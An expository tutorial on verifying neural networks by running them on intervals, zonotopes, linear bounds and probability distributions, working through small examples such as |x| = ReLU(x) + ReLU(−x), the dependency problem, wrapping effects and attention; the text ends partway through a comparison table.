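# Analysing neural networks with other algebras: intervals, probability distributions and semirings

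## Running a network on values other than numbers

A neural network is a program that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and computes another list, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. Its constants, often millions of them, come from training rather than from a programmer. The program uses only multiplication by a constant, addition, and one or two simple fixed functions.

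The usual way to find out how a network behaves is to run it on some inputs, but this covers only the inputs somebody tried. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) took an image of a handwritten 8 with 84 bright pixels and asked whether a network would still classify it as an 8 if any of those pixels became brighter, by any amount up to full white. In 64-bit arithmetic there are more than 10^1154 such images, so testing can cover only a tiny share of them.

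An alternative is to keep the same program but run it on values other than numbers. If an interval, such as 0.9 to 1, replaces a number and each operation has a rule for intervals, the program returns an interval of possible outputs. With a probability distribution and suitable rules, it returns a description of how the outputs are distributed. One run can then cover infinitely many ordinary runs, but the resulting interval may be wider than necessary, or the distribution only approximate.

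### The network as a graph of operations

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) treats a network as a computation graph, in which each node performs one operation on the values from earlier nodes. Most networks arrange the nodes in layers. An affine layer computes Wx + b, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The entries of W are called weights, and the entries of b are called biases. An activation layer applies a fixed nonlinear function to each value separately. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A neuron is one slot in a layer, and its activation is the number it holds during a run.

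The graph has no loops. Even a recurrent network, whose diagram shows a node feeding itself, unrolls into a loop-free graph for any input of known length. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a network as a straight-line program, a fixed sequence of assignments that are each executed once. Without loops, a network avoids much of the difficulty of analysing ordinary programs, but its many nonlinear steps still make it hard to analyse.

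One very small network is enough to compare the methods:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

It has one input, two hidden neurons and one output. The first affine layer has weights 1 and −1, the second has weights 1 and 1, and all biases are 0. The network computes |x|, because one ReLU always passes on the size of x while the other gives 0. Here is the run on x = 0.5:

| Node | Operation | Value |
|---|---|---|
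| a | x | 0.5 |
| b | −x | −0.5 |
| p | ReLU(a) | 0.5 |
| q | ReLU(b) | 0 |
| y | p + q | 0.5 |

### One graph, many algebras

Nothing in the middle column requires the values to be numbers. All it needs is a meaning for "negate", "ReLU" and "add". An algebra is a set of values together with a rule for every operation the network uses, and the real numbers with ordinary arithmetic are just the most familiar one. The term "interpretation" does the same job for van Emden and Moa, in *The Fundamental Theorems of Interval Analysis*: a set D, plus a function from n elements of D to one element of D for each operation symbol with n arguments. Cousot (2021), in *Dynamic abstract interpretation*, writes a single evaluator for arithmetic expressions with the set of values as a parameter. The parameter can be the reals, the floating-point numbers a computer actually stores, or intervals. The definition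 of the evaluator stays the same, and only the constants and the minus sign inside it change their meaning. (Conal Elliott's "Compiling to categories" has a compiler make this kind of exchange automatically.)

The example can also start from an interval, such as [−1, 1], instead of 0.5. Every row of the table then holds an interval, and the last one should contain every value that |x| takes as x moves from −1 to 1. The true range is [0, 1], so any interval that contains it is correct, though narrower ones are better.

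The network can also be run on a mean-variance pair. Starting from (0, 1), for example, treats the input x as random, with mean 0 and variance 1. Every row then holds a pair, and the last should be the mean and variance of |x|. If x is Gaussian, the true values are √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36. A computed mean of 0.7 or 0.9 would be off by about 0.1, and neither error is safer than the other, because a single number cannot contain the true value the way an interval can.

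An algebra works on the graph, not on the function the graph computes. Different expressions can compute the same function, or as van Emden and Moa put it, "Expressions are not functions". A graph with a single absolute-value node would compute the same function as the one in the table but could yield a narrower interval. The graph in the table uses x twice, and the interval rules treat the two uses as independent, which is known as the dependency problem.

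Different algebras also suit different questions. Intervals and other ways of describing sets are used to find what can happen. For example, y cannot exceed 1 if x stays between −1 and 1. Distributions are used to find how likely something is. With a standard Gaussian input, y exceeds 1 about 32% of the time. Other algebras are used to trace which routes through the graph carry the effect of the input. At x = 0.5, a small change in x reaches y entirely through p, since q is 0 and stays there. These algebras operate on sensitivities, and many of them are semirings, which are sets with an addition and a multiplication but not necessarily a subtraction.

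These results cannot be converted into one another. An output range of [0, 1] does not show whether values near 1 are common or very rare, and a probability of one in a million does not rule an event out.

### Soundness, and why it carries over to the whole network

For an algebra of sets, the property that matters first is soundness. Write γ(a) for the set of numbers that a description a stands for. If a is the interval [l, u], then γ(a) is every number from l to u. Let f be an operation on numbers and F the rule that replaces it. (F is a propagation rule. Verification papers say "abstract transformer", which has nothing to do with the transformer architecture of language models.) The rule is sound if, for every description a and every number x,

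x ∈ γ(a) implies f(x) ∈ γ(F(a)).

The same condition applies to an operation with several inputs, where each input lies in its own described set. An analysis of a whole network is sound if the output lies in the computed set whenever the input lies in the described set.

If the rule for each operation is sound, the whole analysis is sound. To prove this, we list the nodes in the order the program computes them, so that each node comes after the nodes it reads. We then run the network twice, once on any number x from the input set and once on the description of that set. We claim that at every node, the number from the first run lies in the set from the second.

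- At the input node this holds, because x came from the input set.
- Suppose it holds at all nodes up to some point, and the next node applies f to earlier numbers v₁, …, vₖ whose descriptions are a₁, …, aₖ. Each vᵢ lies in γ(aᵢ). Since F is sound, f(v₁, …, vₖ) lies in γ(F(a₁, …, aₖ)), which is the claim for this node.

The network has finitely many nodes, so repeating the argument node by node eventually covers the output. Since x was an arbitrary input in the set, the result holds for every input in it. Van Emden and Moa give essentially this proof for expressions, by induction on their depth. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) states the result for networks run on intervals, and Gehr and colleagues state it for any family of describable sets that supports a few standard operations.

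This saves a lot of work, because nobody has to devise an analysis for each new network. In a poster on the same system, Gehr and colleagues note that one rule per type of layer is enough. Their full paper breaks the layers down further, into affine maps and case distinctions. ReLU becomes "keep the value if it is at least 0, otherwise replace it with 0", and a convolutional layer, which slides one small set of weights across an image, becomes an affine layer with repeated weights, followed by ReLU.

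The proof also holds whether or not v₁ and v₂ rise and fall together, and however large the sets are. Even a rule that always returns "some number between minus and plus infinity" is sound. Soundness alone is therefore easy to achieve, and it is harder to make a rule tight as well. Singh and colleagues point out that composing the tightest sound rules for two operations may not give the tightest sound rule for the two together.

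Gehr and colleagues give a small example of how a loose approximation can make a true property impossible to prove. The function that sends (x₁, x₂) to (2x₁ − x₂, x₂) is applied to four inputs, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The first output takes the values −1, 1, −1 and 2, so it never falls below −2. The smallest box around the four inputs has x₁ from 0 to 2 and x₂ from 1 to 3. This box also contains (0, 3), where the first output is −3, so one cannot prove the bound of −2 with boxes. A zonotope, which is a centre plus a weighted sum of shared noise terms, can fit the points more closely. The one in the paper gives a first output between −2 and 2, which is just enough to prove the bound.

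If a sound analysis proves a property, the property holds. If the proof fails, the property may be false, or the description may be too coarse to prove it. Exact analysis is possible for ReLU networks, but Singh and colleagues note that checking their robustness (whether small changes to an input leave the classification unchanged) is NP-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem. Practical analyses therefore trade precision for less computation. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) places general polyhedra at the precise, computationally demanding end of the range, intervals at the other end, and several families designed for networks in between.

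### Why distributions come without the guarantee

Sets, too, can end up with a shape that the chosen family cannot describe. Such a set can always be replaced with a larger one that the family can describe. The larger set still contains the true values, so the proof above still holds. A probability distribution cannot be enlarged in this way because its total must be 1 and adding probability in one place means removing it from another.

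Affine layers turn jointly Gaussian inputs into Gaussian outputs, but ReLU does not. Let x be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, as before. Half of the time x is negative, so p = ReLU(x) is exactly 0 with probability one half, and the rest of its distribution is the right half of the bell curve. The obvious way to continue is to approximate p by a Gaussian with the same mean, about 0.399, and the same variance, about 0.341. This approximation gives a probability of about 25% to negative values, which a ReLU can never produce.

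Applying ReLU a second time shows the effect of replacing p with the stand-in. The real p is never negative, so the second ReLU leaves it unchanged, with a mean of 0.399. Applying ReLU to the stand-in gives a mean of 0.485, which is more than 20% too high. Each step computes the mean and variance correctly for its input, but the second step's input is the wrong distribution. If every step is sound, the final result is sound too, but computing the mean and variance exactly at each step does not guarantee that the final values are correct.

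The analysis regains its guarantee if it bounds both the distance between the approximate and true distributions and how much later layers can increase that distance. Without these bounds, the result is an estimate.

A single run with y = 4 refutes a guarantee such as "for every x in this set, y is at most 3", whereas checking an estimate such as "the mean of y is about 0.8" requires averaging many runs. The estimate may still be more useful, since a mean that is off by 2% is more informative about a network than a guaranteed range so wide that it includes every answer of interest. But an estimate can be badly wrong without any sign of it, so it cannot support a claim such as "this controller never exceeds the speed limit".

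### Where the ideas came from

Interval arithmetic grew out of a concern about rounding errors. A computer cannot store 0.1 exactly, because 0.1 has no finite binary expansion, and such small errors can build up in a long calculation. The mathematician Ramon Moore proposed carrying a lower and an upper bound through the calculation instead of a single rounded number. According to the tributes in *Ramon E. Moore (1929–2015)* (2016), Moore conceived of interval analysis in 1958 and published the first systematic book on it, *Interval Analysis*, in 1966. His forerunners, listed in Reliable Computing's *Early Papers on Interval Computations*, include R. C. Young, who worked out an algebra of many-valued numbers, and later P. S. Dwyer, M. Warmus and T. Sunaga. Sunaga's paper on interval algebra appeared in 1958.

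Guaranteed bounds can help find programming errors. According to one of the tributes, George Corliss spent a summer using them to remove more than 100 errors from a piece of software. When the true answer was 0, an interval such as [1, 2] × 10⁻¹⁶ revealed an error because it excluded 0. In ordinary arithmetic, Corliss would have accepted such a small number as correct. Moore also readily told people that the interval version of Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, gave bounds that were far too wide.

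The general theory came from computer science. In *Abstract interpretation*, Cousot and Cousot (1977) proposed replacing a program's exact meaning with a coarser one that a computer can calculate and that provably covers the exact one. They presented this as a unified approach to program analyses that had seemed unrelated. Cousot later derived interval arithmetic as a sound abstract interpretation of programs on real numbers, and said it was perhaps the first dynamic analysis of programs.

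Gehr and colleagues applied the theory to neural networks in 2018. Their system, AI2, proved robustness properties of convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons. On fully connected networks of 1,200 neurons or more, it took a few minutes to check properties that took Reluplex, an exact solver, hours. AI2 took its boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra from a general library for program analysis. Researchers have since designed families of sets specifically for neural networks, and Singh and colleagues report that these scale to networks with up to a million neurons or more than 100 layers.

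## Interval arithmetic, layer by layer

The interval rules for sums and differences combine the endpoints:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

A difference is smallest when the first number is as small as possible and the second as large as possible, which is why c and d change places. With products the signs matter, so the rule computes all four endpoint products and keeps the smallest and the largest:

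[a, b] · [c, d] = [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)]

For example, [−1, 2] · [3, 4] = [−4, 8].

An activation function σ that never decreases maps [l, u] to [σ(l), σ(u)]. This covers ReLU and the S-shaped functions tanh and sigmoid. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, falls to about −0.17 near z = −0.75 before it rises. On [−2, 0] its endpoint values are −0.05 and 0, so bounds computed only from the endpoints would exclude the dip and be unsound. Correct bounds also take into account the value at any turning point inside the interval.

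Each of these rules gives the exact range of its operation if the operands can vary independently. The bounds in this section are loose only when the operands depend on each other.

### A whole linear layer at once

For an affine layer Wx + b, it is easier to describe each interval by its centre c = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2. The layer then acts on the two separately:

new centre = Wc + b

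new radius = |W|r

Here |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. Changing input j by at most rⱼ changes output i by at most |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ. In the worst case, all the inputs push the output in the same direction, so these amounts add up. For example, if a neuron computes 3x₁ − 2x₂, with x₁ = 2 ± 0.1 and x₂ = 1 ± 0.3, its output has centre 4 and radius 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, so the interval is [3.1, 4.9].

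*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) uses the centre-and-radius form for affine layers and switches back to endpoints for activations. Interval bound propagation (IBP) runs the network on intervals, with one lower and one upper bound per neuron. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) writes the same affine rule with endpoints. The lower bound is calculated by multiplying positive weights by lower input bounds and negative weights by upper ones, and the upper bound by doing the reverse. This takes four matrix multiplications per affine layer, compared with two for the centre-and-radius form and one for an ordinary run. With centre and radius, IBP therefore takes about as much compute as two ordinary runs, however many inputs the box contains.

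### The example on [−1, 1]

The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) now runs on every x between −1 and 1 at once:

| Node | Operation | Interval | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | x | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| b | −x | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| p | ReLU(a) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| q | ReLU(b) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| y | p + q | [0, 2] | [0, 1] |

Every row except the last is exact. For y to reach 2, p and q would both have to be 1, but p = 1 requires x = 1 and q = 1 requires x = −1. One of p and q is always 0, so the pairs (p, q) that occur form an L along two sides of the unit square. The intervals cover the whole square, including the corner (1, 1), where the sum is largest.

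This is the dependency problem, and it is easiest to see if we remove the two ReLUs. The network then computes x + (−x), or x − x, which is always 0. On [−1, 1] the difference rule gives

[−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−2, 2].

The rule receives two intervals and no record that both stand for the same x, so it has to allow for one copy being 1 while the other is −1. The same problem occurs in expressions with constants and more variables. In *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) add 1 + x + 2y to 1 − x − 2y + z, with all three variables in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic returns [−5, 9], but the sum simplifies to 2 + z, whose range is [1, 3].

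### Two programs for one function

Interval addition and multiplication are still commutative and associative, but two other laws fail. The first is that every element has an additive inverse. Adding two intervals adds their widths, so no interval added to [−1, 1] gives [0, 0]. Only intervals containing a single number have an additive inverse.

The second is the distributive law. In its place there is only an inclusion, called sub-distributivity:

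A · (B + C) ⊆ A · B + A · C

In A(B + C), a single number from A multiplies the whole sum, whereas A appears twice in AB + AC and the two copies can take different values. With A = [−1, 1], B = 1 and C = −1, A(B + C) is 0 and AB + AC is [−2, 2].

Cancelling or factoring can change the interval a formula gives, even though the function stays the same. On [−1, 1], the product x · x gives [−1, 1], because interval arithmetic treats the two copies of x as independent, so one could be −1 and the other 1. A separate squaring rule takes x only once and gives the exact range, [0, 1]. Even with that rule, x² + x gives [−1, 2], while (x + ½)² − ¼ gives the true range, [−¼, 2]. A formula built from exact rules gives the exact range of a continuous function if each variable appears only once. Networks are far from meeting this condition, because each neuron usually feeds many neurons in the next layer,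 so the same variables appear many times in the formula for the output.

Rewriting an expression can also widen its bounds. The function |x| equals 2·ReLU(x) − x, which needs only one ReLU. On [−1, 1] this version gives [0, 2] − [−1, 1] = [−1, 3], which is twice as wide as the result in the table and no longer rules out negative values of y.

If several versions are available, we can run them all and intersect the results, because the true value lies in every sound interval. Coward, Constantinides and Drane (2022), in *Combining E-Graphs with Abstract Interpretation*, automate this with an e-graph, a data structure that stores many equivalent expressions compactly. One of their examples has x in [0, 1] and y in [1, 2]:

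| Expression | Interval |
|---|---|
| 1 − 2y/(x + y) | [−3, 1/3] |
| (x − y)/(x + y) | [−2, 0] |
| 2x/(x + y) − 1 | [−1, 1] |

All three expressions compute the same function. None of their intervals is tight, but the intersection, [−1, 0], is the true range. *Optimism in Equality Saturation* (2025) also intersects the intervals of two expressions once rewriting has shown them to be equivalent.

For classifiers, Gowal and colleagues combine the last linear layer with the comparison of class scores. To prove that the network always picks class 1, it is enough to show that z₂ − z₁, class 2's score minus class 1's, stays below 0. Suppose a hidden value h lies in [0, 1], and the last layer computes z₁ = 2h + 1 and z₂ = 2h. The scores get the intervals [1, 3] and [0, 2], so the upper bound on z₂ − z₁ is 2 − 1 = 1, and the proof fails. If we substitute the formulas into the difference first, h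 cancels and leaves −1, so the proof succeeds. Gowal and colleagues do this for every classifier they train. It takes little computation and never loosens the bound, but it removes only the looseness introduced by the last linear layer.

Rewriting a formula by hand can also determine whether a proof in control engineering works. In *Learning certified neural network controllers using contraction and interval analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) wanted to guarantee that a controller makes nearby trajectories converge. They found that bounding the standard symmetric matrix condition directly was needlessly loose because of "poor dependency management", so they bounded an asymmetric matrix function instead. They then trained a controller with a verified region for a quadrotor drone model with ten state variables in under ten minutes.

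### How the looseness grows with depth

Each layer passes only the box around its outputs to the next layer. If the true set of outputs is not a box, the box also includes points the layer can't produce, and this excess grows through later layers. Krukowski and colleagues call this the "wrapping effect", a term from the study of differential equations.

Rotations show how interval bounds can loosen from layer to layer. A layer that rotates the plane by 45° turns the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] into a diamond, and the smallest box around the diamond has radius √2. Interval arithmetic passes only this box to the next layer, so a second 45° rotation gives a box of radius 2, although the two rotations together map the original square onto itself. After eight layers, a full turn has returned every point to where it started, but the interval radius is 16.

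Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give a formula for the loss in a network of two linear layers without activations. If every input has radius ε, the radii are

true: |W₂W₁|ε layer by layer: |W₂||W₁|ε

where ε now stands for a vector with one radius per input. In the true radius, contributions that reach an output along different routes can cancel before we take absolute values. In the layer-by-layer radius they cannot. The two agree exactly when, for each input and each output, all the routes between them contribute with the same sign. The example without its ReLUs has one route with weight 1 and one with weight −1, so its true radius is 0 and its interval radius is 2.

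Random weights show how large the gap typically is. Suppose each neuron has n inputs of radius r, with independent Gaussian weights of mean 0 and standard deviation s.

- **The interval.** The new radius is r times the sum of n absolute weights. The mean of |W| is s√(2/π), so the radius grows by a factor of about ns√(2/π).
- **A typical perturbation.** Move each input by r, up or down at random. The n contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum has a typical size of s√n · r. The growth factor is s√n.

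Dividing the first factor by the second gives √(2n/π). The scale s cancels, so making all the weights smaller shrinks both factors without changing their ratio.

A ReLU after each layer changes the constant. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, show that it halves the interval width on average. With zero biases, flipping the signs of a neuron's weights turns its interval [l, u] into [−u, −l], and both cases are equally likely. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, the widths after ReLU in the two cases add up to u − l, so their average is half of it. A small perturbation passes through about half of the neurons, the active ones. This halves its mean square and so divides its typical size by √2, not by 2. The ratio between the two growth factors becomes

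√(2n/π) · (1/2) · √2 = √(n/π).

A common way to start training, He initialisation, sets s² = 2/n. A typical small perturbation then keeps its size from layer to layer, while the interval grows by a factor of √(n/π) per layer. With 576 inputs per neuron the factor is 13.54, and Shi and colleagues measured the same value in an untrained convolutional network. Over five such layers, the interval grows by a factor of 13.54⁵, or about 455,000. Intervals of radius 0.001 would end up with an average radius of about 455, while a random perturbation of size 0.001 would stay about the same size.

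This comparison is a little unfair to intervals, because a sound bound must cover the worst perturbation, not just a typical one. Krukowski and colleagues instead compare the interval bound with the worst case. For a chain of k random rotations in n dimensions, the smallest box around the true outputs has a radius of about √(2n/π), whatever k is. Interval arithmetic applied layer by layer gives a radius of about (√(2n/π))^k. The first layer's growth is therefore real, but each later layer loosens the bound by another factor of about √(2n/π).

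Mao and colleagues measure the gap as tightness, the true radius divided by the interval radius. A tightness of 1 means the interval is exact. At initialisation, two linear layers with 500 neurons between them have a tightness of about 0.056, so the interval is roughly 18 times too wide. Tightness falls in proportion to 1/√n as the width n grows, and exponentially with depth.

Training does not necessarily make the intervals tight. Mao and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, on images altered to mislead it. Its tightness, measured for very small boxes, was 0.001 or 0.007, depending on the size of the alterations. Intervals can be hundreds of times too wide even for a shallow network that resists attacks well. Training with the interval bounds themselves can bring tightness close to 1, but it reduces accuracy.

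### Attention

Transformers, the networks behind language models, also multiply computed values by one another. In an attention layer, each token (a word or piece of a word) gets a query vector, a key vector and a value vector, all computed from the layer's input. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. The softmax function turns a token's scores a₁, …, aₙ into positive weights that sum to 1,

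sⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₙ)),

and the layer outputs the average of the value vectors with these weights.

*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) describes a simple fallback for bounding attention scores. It bounds each product of a query entry and a key entry by the smallest and largest of the four endpoint products, then adds the intervals. These bounds are sound but can be loose, because the method ignores that queries and keys come from the same input. For example, if the query and key are both x, with x in [−1, 1], the method gives the score x · x the interval [−1, 1] instead of [0, 1].

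In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that small changes to a small transformer's input don't change which token has the highest attention weight. They succeeded about 28 percentage points more often, on average, when they kept the query-key product as an exact quadratic polynomial than when they used a standard tool based on linear bounds. They attribute the gap to interval arithmetic, which destroys the correlations between queries and keys.

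Softmax has a dependency problem of its own, because exp(aⱼ) appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose there are two scores, each in [0, 1]. Both exponentials lie in [1, 2.72] and their sum lies in [2, 5.44], so dividing gives a weight between 0.18 and 1.36. The upper bound is impossible for a weight. Dividing numerator and denominator by exp(a₁) gives an equivalent formula,

s₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(a₂ − a₁)),

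in which each score appears once. The result is [0.27, 0.73], which is exact for independent scores. With more tokens the same idea works: a weight is largest when its own score is at the upper bound and all the others are at their lower bounds. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) does split softmax into exponentials, a reciprocal and a product, but it bounds each piece with linear functions of the input rather than with plain intervals.

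Even exact bounds on each weight leave out that the weights sum to 1. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three tokens:

s₁ in [0.5, 0.7], s₂ in [0.3, 0.5], s₃ in [0.2, 0.4]

Taken separately, these intervals allow s₁ = s₂ = 0.5, so they don't guarantee that token 1 gets the most attention. But the weights must sum to 1, and the lower bounds already do, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Token 1 therefore has the largest weight, by 0.2. The upper bounds add up to 1.6, so if all three value vectors had the entry 1, interval arithmetic would give an "average" anywhere from 1 to 1.6. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by optimising only over weights that sum to 1, which takes time proportional to the number of tokens for each comparison.

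### Splitting the input

The simplest remedy is to cut the input box into smaller boxes, run the network on each, and take the union of the results. This requires no change to the rules or the program. Every input lies in one of the smaller boxes, so the union is sound.

In the example, one cut at 0 is enough. On [0, 1], p is [0, 1] and q is exactly 0, so y is [0, 1]. On [−1, 0], p is exactly 0 and q is [0, 1], so y is again [0, 1]. The union is [0, 1], the true range. A single cut at 0.5 is not enough, because it leaves the piece [−1, 0.5], where the interval computed for y is [0, 1.5]. The cut at 0 works because each ReLU then either passes its input on throughout a piece or returns 0 throughout it, and only one of the two paths from x to y contributes to the output on each piece.

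For x − x, no finite number of cuts brings the bound to exactly 0. With k equal pieces, each piece has width 2/k and gives [−2/k, 2/k]. The bound tightens as k grows, but interval arithmetic still doesn't cancel the two routes within each piece. Boetius and colleagues rely on interval bounds becoming exact as a box shrinks to a point, so enough splitting reaches any desired precision.

Cutting each of d input axes into k parts gives k^d boxes, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For the image with 84 adjustable pixels that Gehr and colleagues analysed, halving every pixel's range would produce 2⁸⁴ boxes, or about 2 × 10²⁵. Analysing them all at a billion boxes per second would take about 600 million years.

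Practical verifiers use branch and bound instead. They split a box only if its bounds leave the question open, and they choose the axis expected to tighten the bounds most. This often keeps the number of boxes manageable, but the worst case remains exponential. It also helps much more with ReLUs that switch on or off inside the box than with lost cancellation. For example, if a network has a tightness of 0.001 and its ReLUs never switch inside the box, each axis would need about 1,000 pieces to bring the interval down to twice the true width. But such a network is a single affine function on that box, so multiplying its matrices together before taking absolute values gives the exact range without splitting. Zonotopes and linear bounds extend this idea to networks whose ReLUs do switch.

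## Zonotopes and linear bounds: keeping track of shared inputs

An interval gives the range of a value but doesn't record which inputs the value depends on. A zonotope records both. It represents each value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols ε₁, ε₂, …, which are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. An input x in [2, 4] becomes 3 + ε₁, and every later value that depends on x contains ε₁ with its own coefficient.

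For a whole layer, *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) writes the zonotope as a centre vector plus a matrix times the vector of noise symbols. With c for the centre and G for the matrix, this is

c + Gε.

G has one row per neuron and one column per noise symbol. The range of neuron i is cᵢ plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in row i.

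An affine layer turns this into

W(c + Gε) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)ε,

which is again a zonotope with the same noise symbols. As *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, this rule is exact. If x is ε₁, then x − x is ε₁ − ε₁ = 0, where intervals gave [−2, 2]. Eight rotations by 45° return G to its starting value, so the range keeps its radius of 1, while the interval radius grew to 16. The analysis takes absolute values only when it reads off a range, after contributions along different routes have had the chance to cancel.

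### The ReLU rule

Let l and u be the lowest and highest values of z that the zonotope allows. If l ≥ 0, ReLU leaves z unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it returns 0. Neither case adds approximation error. Neurons with l < 0 < u are the difficult ones. Verification papers call them unstable because their ReLU is on for some inputs in the set and off for others.

No linear expression can follow the kink, so the rule uses a line λz and bounds the error. On [l, u] the error ReLU(z) − λz is smallest at z = 0, where it is 0. It is largest at one of the two ends, where it equals −λl or (1 − λ)u. The slope λ = u/(u − l) makes these two values equal, and any other slope would raise one of them. The error then lies between 0 and −ul/(u − l), which is positive because l is negative. The rule adds the middle of this range as an offset and covers the rest with a new noise symbol:

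ReLU(z) = λz + μ + με_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

The equals sign means that for every z in the range, some ε_new between −1 and 1 makes the equation true. The same method works for smooth activation functions. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies it to elementwise nonlinear layers in general, using a linear approximation plus an interval for its error.

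For y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], both hidden neurons have l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = ½ and μ = ¼:

| Node | Zonotope | Range | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | ε₁ | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| b | −ε₁ | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| p | ½ε₁ + ¼ + ¼ε₂ | [−½, 1] | [0, 1] |
| q | −½ε₁ + ¼ + ¼ε₃ | [−½, 1] | [0, 1] |
| y | ½ + ¼ε₂ + ¼ε₃ | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

The final range is exact because ε₁ cancels in the last row. The ranges for p and q are worse than with intervals, though, because they include negative values, which a ReLU never produces.

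The result is exact partly because the input range is symmetric. On [−1, 0.5] the slopes become 1/3 and 2/3, so x no longer cancels completely. The zonotope gives [−1/6, 1], while intervals give [0, 1.5] and the true range is [0, 1].

### Why neither intervals nor zonotopes always win

A function with two inputs shows the trade-off more clearly:

y = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b), with a and b in [−1, 1].

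The output is always 0, a + b, a − b or their sum 2a, so it never exceeds 2, and the true range is [0, 2]. Intervals give each ReLU the range [0, 2] and the sum [0, 4]. With ε₁ for a and ε₂ for b, both ReLUs have λ = ½ and μ = ½, and the zonotope is

y = 1 + ε₁ + ½ε₃ + ½ε₄,

with range [−1, 3]. Its upper bound beats the interval bound because b has cancelled. Its lower bound is worse, because each ReLU now has a range that starts at −1.

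This happens at every unstable neuron. Intervals give a single ReLU its exact range, [0, u], while the zonotope rule gives a wider one, [ul/(u − l), u]. The zonotope also records how the neuron depends on the inputs, but this helps only if terms cancel later. Nothing cancels in ReLU(x) + ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], so intervals give the exact range, [0, 2], and the zonotope gives [−1, 2].

A verifier can again run both and intersect the results, which gives [0, 3] for the two-input function.

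### Two lines around each ReLU

The zonotope rule encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines. The lines don't have to be parallel. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, introduced DeepPoly, which gives each neuron one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound. CROWN, a closely related method from 2018, also propagates linear bounds. For an unstable ReLU the two lines are

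αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line is sound because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. With α = 0, the two lines and the right edge form a triangle, which a zonotope can't represent because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre.

The tightest convex shape around the ReLU's graph is bounded below by two lines, 0 and z, and has half the area of the zonotope's parallelogram. DeepPoly keeps only one of these lines, because a later neuron that adds k such ReLUs could combine their lower lines in 2^k ways.

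To bound an output, the method starts at the output and substitutes backwards. For an upper bound, it replaces each ReLU that has a positive coefficient by its upper line and each one with a negative coefficient by its lower line. For a lower bound it does the opposite. It then substitutes the affine layer below, collects terms, and continues until only inputs remain. In the two-input example each upper line is ½z + 1, so

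y ≤ ½(a + b) + 1 + ½(a − b) + 1 = a + 2 ≤ 3.

With lower slope 0, the lower bound is 0 + 0 = 0, so the result is [0, 3]. Using the ranges of the two ReLUs instead of their lines would have given [0, 4], the same as interval arithmetic.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues use this function in a slightly deeper network with two outputs and want to prove that the first output is always larger. The separate output ranges only place the difference in [−1, 5.5], which includes negative values and so doesn't prove the property. Substituting the difference back to the inputs gives [1, 4], which proves it because every value is positive.

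Each pair of lines depends on l and u, so the method has to bound the neurons layer by layer, with a backward substitution for each neuron. Sigmoid and tanh need different lines. If z can be negative or positive, DeepPoly uses the smaller of the function's slopes at l and u. Both lines have this slope, and the lower one passes through the left end of the graph and the upper one through the right end.

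### Choosing the lower slope

DeepPoly chooses α separately for each neuron. It takes 0 if u ≤ −l and 1 otherwise, whichever encloses the smaller area. This rule ignores what later layers do with the neuron, and it can choose badly. For |x| on [−1, 0.5], it gives ReLU(x) slope 0 and ReLU(−x) slope 1. In general the lower bound is

y ≥ α₁x − α₂x = (α₁ − α₂)x,

so the area rule gives −x, which can be as low as −0.5. Any two equal slopes would give 0, the true minimum.

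α-CROWN extends CROWN by treating the slopes as parameters and improving them by gradient ascent on the bound. At the starting slopes α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1, the minimum occurs at x = 0.5, so the bound rises if α₁ increases or α₂ decreases. One step of size 1 moves both slopes to 0.5 and raises the bound to 0. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimisation can stop at any time.

| Method | \|x\| on [−1, 1] | \|x\| on [−1, 0.5] | Two-input example |
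|---|---|---|---|
| True range | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] |
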